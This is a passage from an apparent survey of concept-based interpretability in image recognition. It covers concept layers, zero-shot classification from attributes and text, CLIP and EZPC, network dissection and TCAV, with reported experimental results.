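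The success of end-to-end networks was weak evidence that using named concepts reduces accuracy, because these networks also had more training data and far better low-level features than Object Bank or classemes. A fair test would give a concept model the same advantages. Still, results like this made the conclusion seem natural. Bucher and colleagues described their own design as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, called end-to-end training the key to deep learning's performance and also the main obstacle to inspecting it.

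### Concept layers inside deep networks

By 2018 some researchers were building systems for particular tasks in which deep networks detected named concepts and the rest of the system worked from those concepts. Earlier work had used concepts mainly to improve accuracy or speed, but these researchers mainly wanted to be able to inspect what the system had detected before it gave an answer.

Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues applied the idea to eye disease in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). One network turned a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map that labeled each point with a type of tissue or a sign of disease. A second network used only this map to suggest diagnoses and recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. Its referral recommendations were at least as good as those of experts. The map also made it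 easier to switch to a different scanner, because the developers had to retrain only the first network.

Bucher and colleagues built a system whose final stage receives only text describing the photograph. One network writes a caption, and others generate and answer ten questions about the photograph, such as what colour something is. On COCO, the system scored 51.6 with the caption alone, 49.9 with the questions and answers alone, and 56.0 with both. With captions and answers written by people, it scored 72.2, compared with 61.1 using the network's activations. Most of the loss therefore came from errors in the automatic descriptions rather than from the use of words.

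A user could also edit the text. In an image search, changing "zebras" to "cows" in the answers changed which pictures the system returned. To test whether the text helped people notice mistakes, Bucher and colleagues showed users 1,000 photographs with their descriptions and asked which objects were missing from the descriptions or wrongly included. The users found 521 of the classifier's 1,202 errors, and about 60% of the errors they reported were real. Discarding the 4% of labels they doubted raised mean average precision from 54.3 to 84.2. But the users could see the photographs, so some of this improvement may have come from their own ability to recognise the objects.

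Losch and colleagues worked on street scenes, where the task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as "road" or "car". They added a concept layer to PSPNet, a network that already did this well, in three steps:

1. Choose 70 relevant concepts, made up of 59 object parts and 11 materials, such as "door" and "metal".
2. Keep the network fixed and train linear classifiers to predict these concepts from one of its middle layers, using a separate dataset with labelled parts and materials.
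3. Replace that layer's output with the 70 concept scores and retrain only the layers after it.

They measured the share of pixels that the network labelled correctly and the mean overlap between its labels and the correct ones. The overlap for a class is the number of pixels that have that class in both the network's output and the correct labelling, divided by the number that have it in either. Averaging over the classes gives small objects as much weight as roads.

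| Network | Pixels correct (%) | Mean overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2 | 78.5 |
| Original with further training | 95.6 | 76.2 |
| Concept layer after the fourth block | 95.5 | 76.2 |
| Concept layer just before the final layer | 94.3 | 65.1 |

With the concept layer in its best position, mean overlap fell by 2.3 points. It fell by the same amount when Losch and colleagues trained the original network for longer without any concepts, so the layer itself had almost no effect on performance.

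They also tried concepts that had little to do with streets. Relevant concepts worked better in small sets, but with 86 or more concepts the difference was negligible. A wide enough layer can apparently carry the information the task needs whatever its units are called, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the network recognises a car by its doors and metal.

Losch and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing concepts. When they set all the building-related scores to zero in the layer after the fourth block, the overlap for buildings fell from 91.4% to zero, while the overlap for cars hardly changed. Removing the bicycle concepts also cut the overlap for motorbikes from 63.2% to 11.6%, which makes sense because both have wheels and handlebars. When the concept layer was later in the network, removing the building concepts left the overlap for buildings at 25.5%, so the remaining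 scores were enough to identify some of the buildings.

An engineer could now see which concepts the network had detected, but could not easily see how it combined them. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos and colleagues, 2020) points out that the layers between the concepts and the answer were still a complicated non-linear network. A single linear layer would be easier to interpret, but each concept would then add the same amount to the answer regardless of which other concepts were present.

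## From attribute tables to learned text descriptions, 2013–2026

Zero-shot classification needs a description of every class, and until about 2013 this was usually a row of attributes filled in by hand. Such tables are hard to extend. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, pointed out that finer distinctions between classes require more attributes. The full CUB table of bird species has 312, compared with 85 in the animal table. But written descriptions already exist for many classes that lack pictures. *Write a classifier* (2013) gives the example of the bobolink, a bird with several good encyclopedia entries but few images online. Several groups therefore tried to learn the meaning of a class from text.

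### Filling in the table automatically

The earliest attempts kept the named attributes and automated assigning them to classes. Wang, Markert and Everingham's *Learning Models for Object Recognition from Natural Language Descriptions* (2009) used an online nature guide to recognise ten species of butterfly. Their program identified each word's part of speech, picked out phrases such as "white spots", and entered the colours and patterns in a form with a slot for each part of the wing. It found 83% of the entries a person had made in the same forms, and 78% of its own entries were correct.

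The program classified a photograph by comparing the main wing colour and the colours of any spots with each form. It had learned to recognise spots and name colours from marked pictures of butterflies, without species labels. A person had to click on a few points in each photograph to separate the butterfly from its background.

The program identified 54.4% of the butterflies correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When people filled in the forms by hand, accuracy rose only to 56.3%, so the program's mistakes in reading the text had little effect. Volunteers who read one description and chose among ten pictures were right 72% of the time if they were native English speakers and 51% if they weren't. Some of the difficulty came from the guide, which describes the bands of *Heliconius charitonius* as lemon-yellow, though they look white in most photographs. The program recognised none of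 these butterflies, and only 31% of the native speakers who got this description chose the right picture.

Rohrbach, Stark and colleagues, in *What Helps Where* (2010), went back to the 85 animal attributes and to direct attribute prediction, but replaced the hand-made table with one based on how closely each animal's name is related to each attribute's name. One of their measures used the number of results, or hits, from a search engine:

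relatedness = hits(animal and attribute) / (hits(animal) + hits(attribute))

After adjusting for words that score high with everything, they entered a 1 wherever the value exceeded the average for the whole table. The choice of text made a large difference, as the four animals most closely related to "striped" show:

| Source | Top four animals for "striped" |
|---|---|
| Hand-made table | zebra, tiger, skunk, raccoon |
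| Yahoo image search | zebra, skunk, tiger, Persian cat |
| Wikipedia | zebra, skunk, tiger, chihuahua |
| Yahoo web search | zebra, collie, dalmatian, polar bear |
| WordNet, a database of word relations | elephant, seal, mouse, bat |

Two words often appear on the same web page for unrelated reasons, whereas the text around a picture is more likely to describe what is in it. WordNet did badly because the measure relied on its hierarchy of kinds, where animals and their properties are on distant branches.

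Rohrbach and colleagues measured how often a photograph of the right animal scored higher than a photograph of another one. Guessing would give 50%, the hand-made table gave 78.5%, and the best mined table gave 71.6%. Some of the loss came from shortening the attributes for the search engine. "Nest", for example, stood for "keeping their young in a designated, enclosed area".

They also tried leaving attributes out. For each unfamiliar animal, they used text to find the five most related familiar animals, then combined the classifiers for those five. This reached 79.7% with all the text sources combined, slightly better than the hand-made attributes. But performance dropped when they added pictures of the familiar animals to the test. A tiger classifier may help find leopards among unfamiliar animals, but it also responds strongly to tigers. Attributes held up better because each one covers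 a more varied group of animals.

### One score for an image and a class

Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification*, dropped the separate attribute classifiers and trained a single function to score how well an image fits a class:

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is a vector of image features, φ(y) is a vector describing the class, and W is a matrix of learned weights. If φ(y) is a row of the attribute table, then θ(x)ᵀW gives one score per attribute, and multiplying by φ(y) adds up the scores of the attributes the class has. The system picks the class with the highest total. To add a class, a developer only has to supply another φ(y).

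Training aims to rank the right class first. For an image whose true class is y*, each wrong class y adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + F(x, y) − F(x, y*))

The penalty is zero only if the right class leads by at least 1. The method also gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

Suppose that zebras, tigers and whales are all training classes, and that a photograph of a zebra scores 0.9 for "striped", 0.8 for "hooved" and 0.1 for "aquatic". With the yes-or-no rows from the earlier example, zebra's total is 1.7, tiger's is 0.9 and whale's is 0.1. Zebra leads tiger by only 0.8, so training adjusts W. A higher "striped" score would raise both animals' totals equally, so the adjustment raises only the "hooved" score. Training therefore improves attribute scores only as far as this helps separate the classes.

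The longer version of the work, *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, compares this method with direct attribute prediction on the same image features. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 48.5% on ten unseen animals and from 12.3% to 26.9% on 50 unseen birds. About half the gain on the animals came from replacing yes-or-no attribute values with graded ones, such as the share of annotators who thought an animal had the attribute. The method's attribute scores were as good as those of the separate classifiers on the animals but worse on the birds, where they separated images with and without an attribute 59.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the classifiers.

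The formula works with any vector for φ(y), which allowed a fair comparison of different kinds of class description. A vector recording the class's place in the WordNet hierarchy gave 40.4% on the animals and 18.5% on the birds. Word embeddings learned from Wikipedia gave 32.5% and 16.8%. Attributes were still clearly the best description, but word embeddings needed no annotators.

### Word embeddings for thousands of classes

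Word embeddings take little effort to produce, which mattered most when there were very many classes. In *DeViSE* (2013), Frome, Corrado and colleagues used a word embedding for φ(y) and tested the method on up to 20,841 classes without training pictures. They trained a language model on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia to predict which words occur near each other. In the resulting embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "tiger shark" are "bull shark", "blacktip shark" and other sharks.

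Next they took a neural network trained on 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and replaced its final layer with a linear layer that turns the network's output into a vector of 500 or 1,000 numbers. They trained this layer with a ranking penalty much like the one above, which pushes an image's vector closer to the vector for its own label than to those for other labels. At test time, the system returns the labels with the nearest vectors, including labels that had no pictures in the training data.

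On 1,589 unseen classes closely related to the training classes, the first answer was right 6.0% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for guessing, and the right answer was among the first 20 in 36.4% of cases. Over all 20,841 unseen classes, the first answer was right 0.8% of the time, compared with about 0.005% for guessing, and the right answer was among the first 20 in 6.0% of cases. The text therefore carried useful information about appearance, but far too little for a practical classifier.

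The mistakes were also more sensible than those of an ordinary network. For a telephoto lens, a class absent from training, the system's first five answers included "eyepiece", "compound lens" and the correct label, while the ordinary network's first answers were "typewriter keyboard" and "tape player". On the 1,000 training classes, the system was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, at 54.9% against 55.6%. When Frome and colleagues replaced the word embeddings with random vectors, accuracy on those classes fell only a little, but the wrong answers became less closely related to the right ones, which showed that the text had made the mistakes more sensible.

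### Test classes that weren't new

By 2017 researchers had published many zero-shot methods, but had often tested them in incompatible ways. For two of the methods, for example, they had reported results on ten kinds of scene instead of the usual 72. Xian and colleagues ran ten methods under the same conditions and found a more serious problem. Most methods now took their image features from a network already trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes included six of the ten "unseen" animals, among them the leopard and the giant panda. They also included seven of the twelve test classes in Farhadi and colleagues' dataset.

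Xian and colleagues chose new test classes that weren't among the 1,000. On the animals, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 59.9% for label embedding and from 57.1% to 44.1% for direct attribute prediction. The new animals may have been harder to recognise, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. But all the methods had done better on the overlapping classes than on the others, and results hardly changed on birds, where only one of the 50 test species overlapped.

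Accuracy fell much further when the possible answers included the training classes. Each method then had two scores, one for pictures of unseen classes and one for new pictures of the training classes. Xian and colleagues combined the two scores, a and b, with the harmonic mean, H = 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low.

| Method, tested on animals | Unseen only (%) | Unseen, all classes allowed (%) | Familiar, all classes allowed (%) | H |
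|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 44.1 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| Label embedding | 59.9 | 16.8 | 76.1 | 27.5 |

The same problem had appeared in 2013, when Frome and colleagues also allowed their model to answer with the 1,000 training labels. Its first answer on the 1,589 related classes was then correct 0.8% of the time, down from 6.0%. Training had raised the scores of familiar classes, so the model usually gave their labels to pictures of new classes.

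### CLIP

Label embedding learns how to match images to descriptions, but the descriptions are fixed in advance. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the image and text representations together. Their vision-language model, CLIP, has one network for images and another for text, each ending in a linear layer, and both produce vectors of the same length. Ignoring the scaling of these vectors, the score is again θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y), where W is the product of the two linear layers. But φ is now a trained network that accepts any short text, from a class name to a full sentence.

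The training data were 400 million images from the internet with accompanying text. In each step, the model scored all N² combinations of N images and their N texts. Training raised the scores of the N true pairs and lowered the rest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion combinations. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but the model learned slowly because many different captions can fit the same picture. Predicting only which words occur, in any order, was three times as efficient, and matching whole texts to images was four times as efficient as that.

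To classify a photograph, a user lists the possible class names, and CLIP returns the one whose vector is closest to the image's. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on. An earlier system that also learned from text had reached only 11.5% accuracy.

This differs from recognising an animal that one has only read about, because CLIP had very probably trained on captioned pictures of most ImageNet classes. To collect the data, Radford and colleagues searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, including every entry in WordNet, from which ImageNet takes its classes. Under the rule that Xian and colleagues had proposed, those classes wouldn't count as unseen. CLIP did remove the need to label pictures for each new task, which had been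 the original reason for using attributes.

### Getting the names back

The methods behind these gains are harder to interpret than attribute tables. When φ(y) is a row of attributes, each number in θ(x)ᵀW has a name, so a person can check whether the system found stripes, but the dimensions of a word embedding have no names. DeViSE turns a photograph into 500 or 1,000 numbers that, like CLIP's, are useful only together. A user can see that an image lies close to "zebra", but not whether that is because of the stripes, the mane or the grassland.

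CLIP also offered a way around this problem. It can score an image against any phrase, so "black and white stripes" can replace an attribute detector that once needed its own training data. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), Menon and Vondrick generated these phrases by asking GPT-3 which visual features help to distinguish each class in a photo. A vision-language model scores the image against each class's descriptors and predicts the class with the highest average score. The individual scores serve as the explanation.

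GPT-3 had learned from text alone, but much of that text came from people who had seen the things they described. In this respect the method resembles the butterfly program of 2009, with a language model replacing the nature guide and the hand-written extraction rules. The method's descriptors can be more detailed than an attribute table because they can mention colours, shapes, parts, numbers of parts or how things are arranged.

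GPT-3's lists are also less systematic than attribute tables. A table has an entry for "striped" for every class, whereas a list may leave out a property either because the class lacks it or because GPT-3 didn't mention it. A high score for a phrase also doesn't prove that the model found that property in the image. Researchers later tested this by replacing the descriptors with random words.

### Explaining CLIP's own decisions

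Classifying by descriptors changes how the decision is made. More recent work tries to keep CLIP's usual decision, based on class names, and express it in concepts. In 2026, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, introduced a method called EZPC for this. It starts from several thousand phrases that GPT-3 had produced for earlier work, such as "a red head" or "large wings", and gives each phrase j a direction aⱼ among CLIP's vectors. If v is CLIP's vector for the image and t its vector for a class name, the class's score is

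Σⱼ (v · aⱼ)(t · aⱼ)

A concept adds a lot to the score when both the image and the class name match it strongly. The user sees the ten concepts that add the most.

Each direction starts as CLIP's vector for the phrase. Training then balances two aims: keeping each direction close to its starting vector, so that the phrase still describes it, and keeping the predicted class probabilities close to CLIP's. A setting λ controls the weight of the second aim.

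Ozdemir and colleagues compared EZPC with two earlier methods. SpLiCE (2024) rewrites each image's vector as a combination of a few concept vectors, and Z-CBM (2025) reconstructs it from concepts that it retrieves from a large collection. Both have to solve a separate optimisation problem for every image, which made them 59 and 94 times slower than CLIP, while EZPC took about as long as CLIP alone. The comparison used 80% of the classes in each dataset to train EZPC and allowed all classes as answers. The table gives the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two groups of classes, in percent:

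| Method | CIFAR-100 (objects) | ImageNet-100 (objects) | CUB (birds) | ImageNet-1k (objects) | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.8 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 53.0 | 36.2 |
| EZPC | 40.3 | 68.2 | 46.5 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Z-CBM | 36.5 | 58.5 | 18.9 | 46.2 | 35.7 |
| SpLiCE | 27.0 | 38.9 | 7.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |

EZPC lowered performance by about one point on four of the datasets and five on ImageNet-1k. With SigLIP, a stronger vision-language model, the drop on ImageNet-100 was only 0.2 points.

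Accuracy stays close to CLIP's only if the directions can move away from their phrases. At λ = 0.01, which holds them closest to the original vectors, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 35.8%, about half of CLIP's. At λ = 1 it was 68.2%, as in the table. At λ = 100 it reached 69.2%, almost the same as CLIP's, but the concepts stopped making sense. The strongest concept for a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, was "a whiptail lizard", and "a radiator cap" was also in the top ten.

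Even at λ = 1, some concepts don't describe the picture. The top ten for the bunting included "a loud, cuckoo-like call", and those for a picture of the sea included a hammock that wasn't there. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute the hammock to an association with the class. This can happen because the class name contributes as much to each product in the formula as the image does.

The EZPC paper calls its explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up exactly to the score. They are faithful to EZPC's score, but EZPC only approximates CLIP. When the two choose different classes, as they must for some ImageNet-1k images, the explanation is for a decision CLIP didn't make.

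Ozdemir and colleagues also checked where in the image a concept responds. For "a blue-gray body", the strongest response fell on the bird in 96.7% of the indigo bunting pictures, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This is some evidence that the directions respond to relevant parts of the image, but the test covers only two concepts and one species. A direction that responded to small blue birds in general would also pass it.

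## Looking for concepts inside trained networks with network dissection and TCAV

EZPC explains a finished model's decisions in terms of concepts. Researchers had attempted something similar since about 2014, by which time deep networks had replaced attribute systems for most image recognition. They trained a network for accuracy alone, then looked for named concepts inside it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) argues that restricting people to models with a readable structure can be a drawback when they already have an accurate model. A method for finished networks also lets users test concepts that no one thought of before training.

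It wasn't obvious that trained networks would contain human concepts, because their middle layers could carry the necessary information in a form that no human word describes.

### Attributes in networks trained without attribute labels

The first studies reused the attribute datasets. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes*, Ozeki and Okatani (2014) took a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and ran it on Lampert and colleagues' photographs of 50 animals. For each of the 85 attributes, they searched a late layer of 4,096 units for the unit that best separated animals with the attribute from those without it. They measured how much the activations for the two groups overlapped, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for no difference. The best unit for "stripes" scored 0.36. Visual attributes were mostly separated better than non-visual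 ones such as "smelly", whose best unit scored 0.76.

The pictures that activated the "stripes" unit most strongly included zebras, raccoons, tigers and skunks. These animals have little else in common visually, so the unit probably responded to stripes. The unit for "hands" had a better score, 0.29, but its top pictures suggested it responded to primates, the only animals with hands in the attribute table. Class-level labels also made some units look worse than they were. The table lists sheep as black because some sheep are, so a unit that accurately detected black would count as wrong on every white sheep.

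Ozeki and Okatani also treated all 4,096 activations as unnamed attributes for zero-shot classification. In place of an attribute table, they used people's judgements of how similar each new animal is to the familiar ones. This gave 62.4% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for direct attribute prediction. They acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair, since the older methods could have used the network's activations too. The network had also already trained on some of the "unseen" animals, a problem that Xian and colleagues later pointed out.

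A concept might also be spread over many units. Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, predicted each of 25 attributes from a weighted sum of about 660,000 activations, taken from every layer of a network. They had only 9,600 labelled images, so an unrestricted sum could have fitted almost any labels. They therefore limited the total size of the weights:

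minimise Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − lᵢ)² subject to Σⱼ |wⱼ| ≤ μ

Here xᵢ is the list of activations for image i, and lᵢ is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. A small μ forces most of the weights to zero. About 1.2% of the activations were enough to reproduce the labels well. On new images, a picture with the attribute scored higher than one without it 89% of the time, compared with 81% for an earlier system that used hand-designed features.

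Escorcia and colleagues then tested whether the network needed these activations to recognise objects. They set the selected activations for all 25 attributes to zero and, for comparison, removed the same number of random activations from the same layers. Removing the attribute activations reduced accuracy much more, in some settings by over 20 percentage points more. Part of this difference may arise because the method selects activations that carry a lot of information of any kind, while a random choice includes many that rarely matter. The effects on particular classes are better evidence. Removing the activations for "black", "brown" and "furry" harmed recognition most for animals such as the Irish setter and the red wolf, and hardly affected it for bathtubs and chains.

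Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked for signs of object recognition in a network trained only to classify scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". They removed parts of each picture, one at a time, for as long as the network still classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom pictures, and paintings in 81% of the art gallery pictures.

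They then paid online workers to name individual units. For each unit, the workers looked at the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly, with the relevant region marked, wrote down the common theme and crossed out the pictures that didn't fit. The last layer that keeps track of position had 256 units, of which 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp.

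The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, but at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for telling scenes apart. This suggests that object detectors form because they help the network classify scenes. But 115 of the 256 units didn't respond to objects, and Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

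### How network dissection names a unit

Naming units by hand takes too long for networks with many thousands of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the work for convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Its output is a map that shows where in the image it responds, so a program can compare the map with labels that people have drawn on the picture. Network dissection has five steps:

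1. Assemble pictures with labels for individual pixels. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one they called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A single pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".
2. Run the network on every picture, record the unit's activation at each position, and find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
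3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold. Call this area M.
4. For each concept, compare M with the area L that has the concept's label.
5. Name the unit after the concept that matches best, and call the unit a detector if the match exceeds 0.04.

The measure of the match is intersection over union, the same overlap that Losch and colleagues used for street scenes:

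IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Both sums include only the pictures that have labels of the relevant kind. The cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose that a unit's strongest activations cover 0.5% of the total image area and that cars cover 1%. The unit counts as a car detector if its activations overlap the cars on just under 0.06% of the total area, so about 88% of its strongest responses can lie outside the cars. The other 12% is still much more than the 1% that would fall on cars by chance. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

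Detectors often exceeded the minimum overlap. Slides from MIT CSAIL (2017), the laboratory that developed the method, report an overlap of 0.13 for a car unit and 0.15 for a road unit in AlexNet, an early deep network with five convolutional layers. In a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer were object detectors. Together they detected 40 different objects, since several units can detect the same one.

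In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the automatic names against human judgement. They started with the units of a scene-trained AlexNet for which people had agreed on a description. Other people then judged whether the human description and the automatic name each fitted most of the pictures that activated the unit. The table shows how many units people could interpret in each layer, how many of these responded to colours, textures and objects, and how often the judges accepted each kind of name.

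| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Object | Human name accepted (%) | Automatic name accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82 | 37 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76 | 56 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83 | 54 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82 | 59 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91 | 71 |

Early layers contain mostly colour and texture units, and later layers contain many more object units. The automatic names were best in the last layer, but even there the judges rejected 29% of them. Some errors occur because the method can't give a unit a name that is missing from the Broden dataset. For example, it gave the name "crosswalk" to a unit that people had described as responding to horizontal lines.

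Deeper networks generally had detectors for more concepts. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts.

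The training task also affected which detectors a network developed. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on single objects, probably because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it. Networks trained without human labels, for example to reassemble a cut-up picture, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour.

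### Rotating the axes

Earlier work had found that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If that were true, it would make little sense to name units, because any direction in a layer's activations would match some concept about as well as a single unit does. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for dogs with activation a and one for sky with activation b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units with activations (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first responds to both dogs and sky, and the second responds to sky except where there is a dog. Neither new unit matches a single concept, but the original activations are easy to recover. For example, subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives a.

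Bau and colleagues did the same with all 256 units at once, using a random rotation Q. If f(x) is the original layer and g is the rest of the network, the rotated layer is Qf(x), and the next stage can undo the rotation exactly:

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotation leaves the network's answers, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations removed fewer. The longer account also reports retraining the network's final layers on the rotated activations to check that learning didn't depend on the original axes. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

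Individual units are therefore much easier to name than random directions, at least in these networks, and a network's accuracy doesn't show whether a layer has nameable units. Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations to speed up training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of concepts with a detector. Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes as it learns.

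After a rotation, the layer still holds the information about dogs, but along a direction that no longer matches a single unit. So failing to find a dog unit doesn't show that a network lacks the concept. The experiment compared units only with random directions. A direction chosen to fit a concept can combine many units, and a single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero.

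### Are the detectors reliable, and does the network need them?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) objected to calling these units object detectors. They found that units given this label by network dissection in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet failed to respond to many examples of their object and responded to many other things. One of the best examples in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues is an aeroplane unit in VGG-16, which separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet pictures with 85.6% accuracy when both groups had equal weight. But only two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are aeroplanes. If the unit made both kinds of error at the same rate, then among 10,000 pictures spread evenly over the classes it would pick out about 17 of the 20 aeroplanes, along with more than 1,400 other pictures. So the unit carries information about aeroplanes but would be a poor detector on its own.

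In the same 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested whether the network relies on such units. For each kind of scene, they found the units whose removal lowered accuracy the most, then set groups of them to zero without retraining. The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy at telling whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5% but hardly changed accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene. When they kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

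These results support the view that the network recognises a scene through a small number of units, many of which match sensible concepts. They don't fully establish what each unit contributes, because a unit named "snow" may also respond to white walls or bright sky, and setting it to zero removes all of these responses at once.

### Testing a concept of the user's choice

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works with directions instead of single units. A user defines a concept with example pictures. For "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A program runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary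 that points towards the striped examples.

The next step is to find out whether this direction affects the answer. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for a picture x, and let h be the score for "zebra" that the rest of the network computes from them. The directional derivative is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move towards "striped":

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

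The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the score changes with each unit's activation. Suppose a layer has two units, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one picture is (2, −1). Then S = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. S is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that picture.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures of the class for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. Only the sign of S counts, so the score would also be 0.8 if stripes made a tiny difference to the network's output for each of those 80 pictures. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

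Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, and a meaningless vector can get a high score by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a direction that raises the class score as often as it lowers it. If the test can't rule out 0.5, they discard the concept. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this removed a high score for "dotted" in zebra pictures. With so many repetitions, however, a small but consistent effect can pass the test, even if the average is only slightly above 0.5.

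Related concepts, such as "striped" and "dotted", tend to have similar vectors. To separate "striped" from similar concepts, a user can replace the random photographs with examples of dotted and meshed textures. The vector for "striped" then points away from those textures in particular. Kim and colleagues used this version for many of their results.

In two widely used networks, TCAV confirmed expected links, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had no training labels for gender. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to identify "arms" as the most important of the concepts tested. This matched an earlier finding that a network's idealised picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

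A TCAV user still has to think of the right concept to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed this step by cutting pictures of a class into pieces, grouping the pieces with similar activations, and ranking the groups by their TCAV scores. For basketball pictures, the most important group showed the players' jerseys, not the ball.

### Tests with captions, people and a doctor

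Explanations are hard to check because people usually don't know what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues built a test case where they roughly knew. They captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained one network with captions that always named the right class. For three others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested all four networks on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it could rely on the picture itself, and if its accuracy fell, it had depended on the caption.

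All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the picture had a high TCAV score in each case. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. The scores followed the networks' behaviour fairly closely. But the test was easy in one respect, since a caption and a cucumber are much easier to separate than two properties that usually occur together, such as stripes and hooves.

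The same networks were used to test saliency maps, the usual alternative at the time. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect the network's answer for one picture. Fifty online workers looked at pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

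This is good evidence that people can misread saliency maps. It is weaker evidence for TCAV, because Kim and colleagues compared the workers' ratings with TCAV scores and didn't ask another group of people to draw conclusions from those scores.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe), and doctors assign them by looking for particular signs. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to one they don't.

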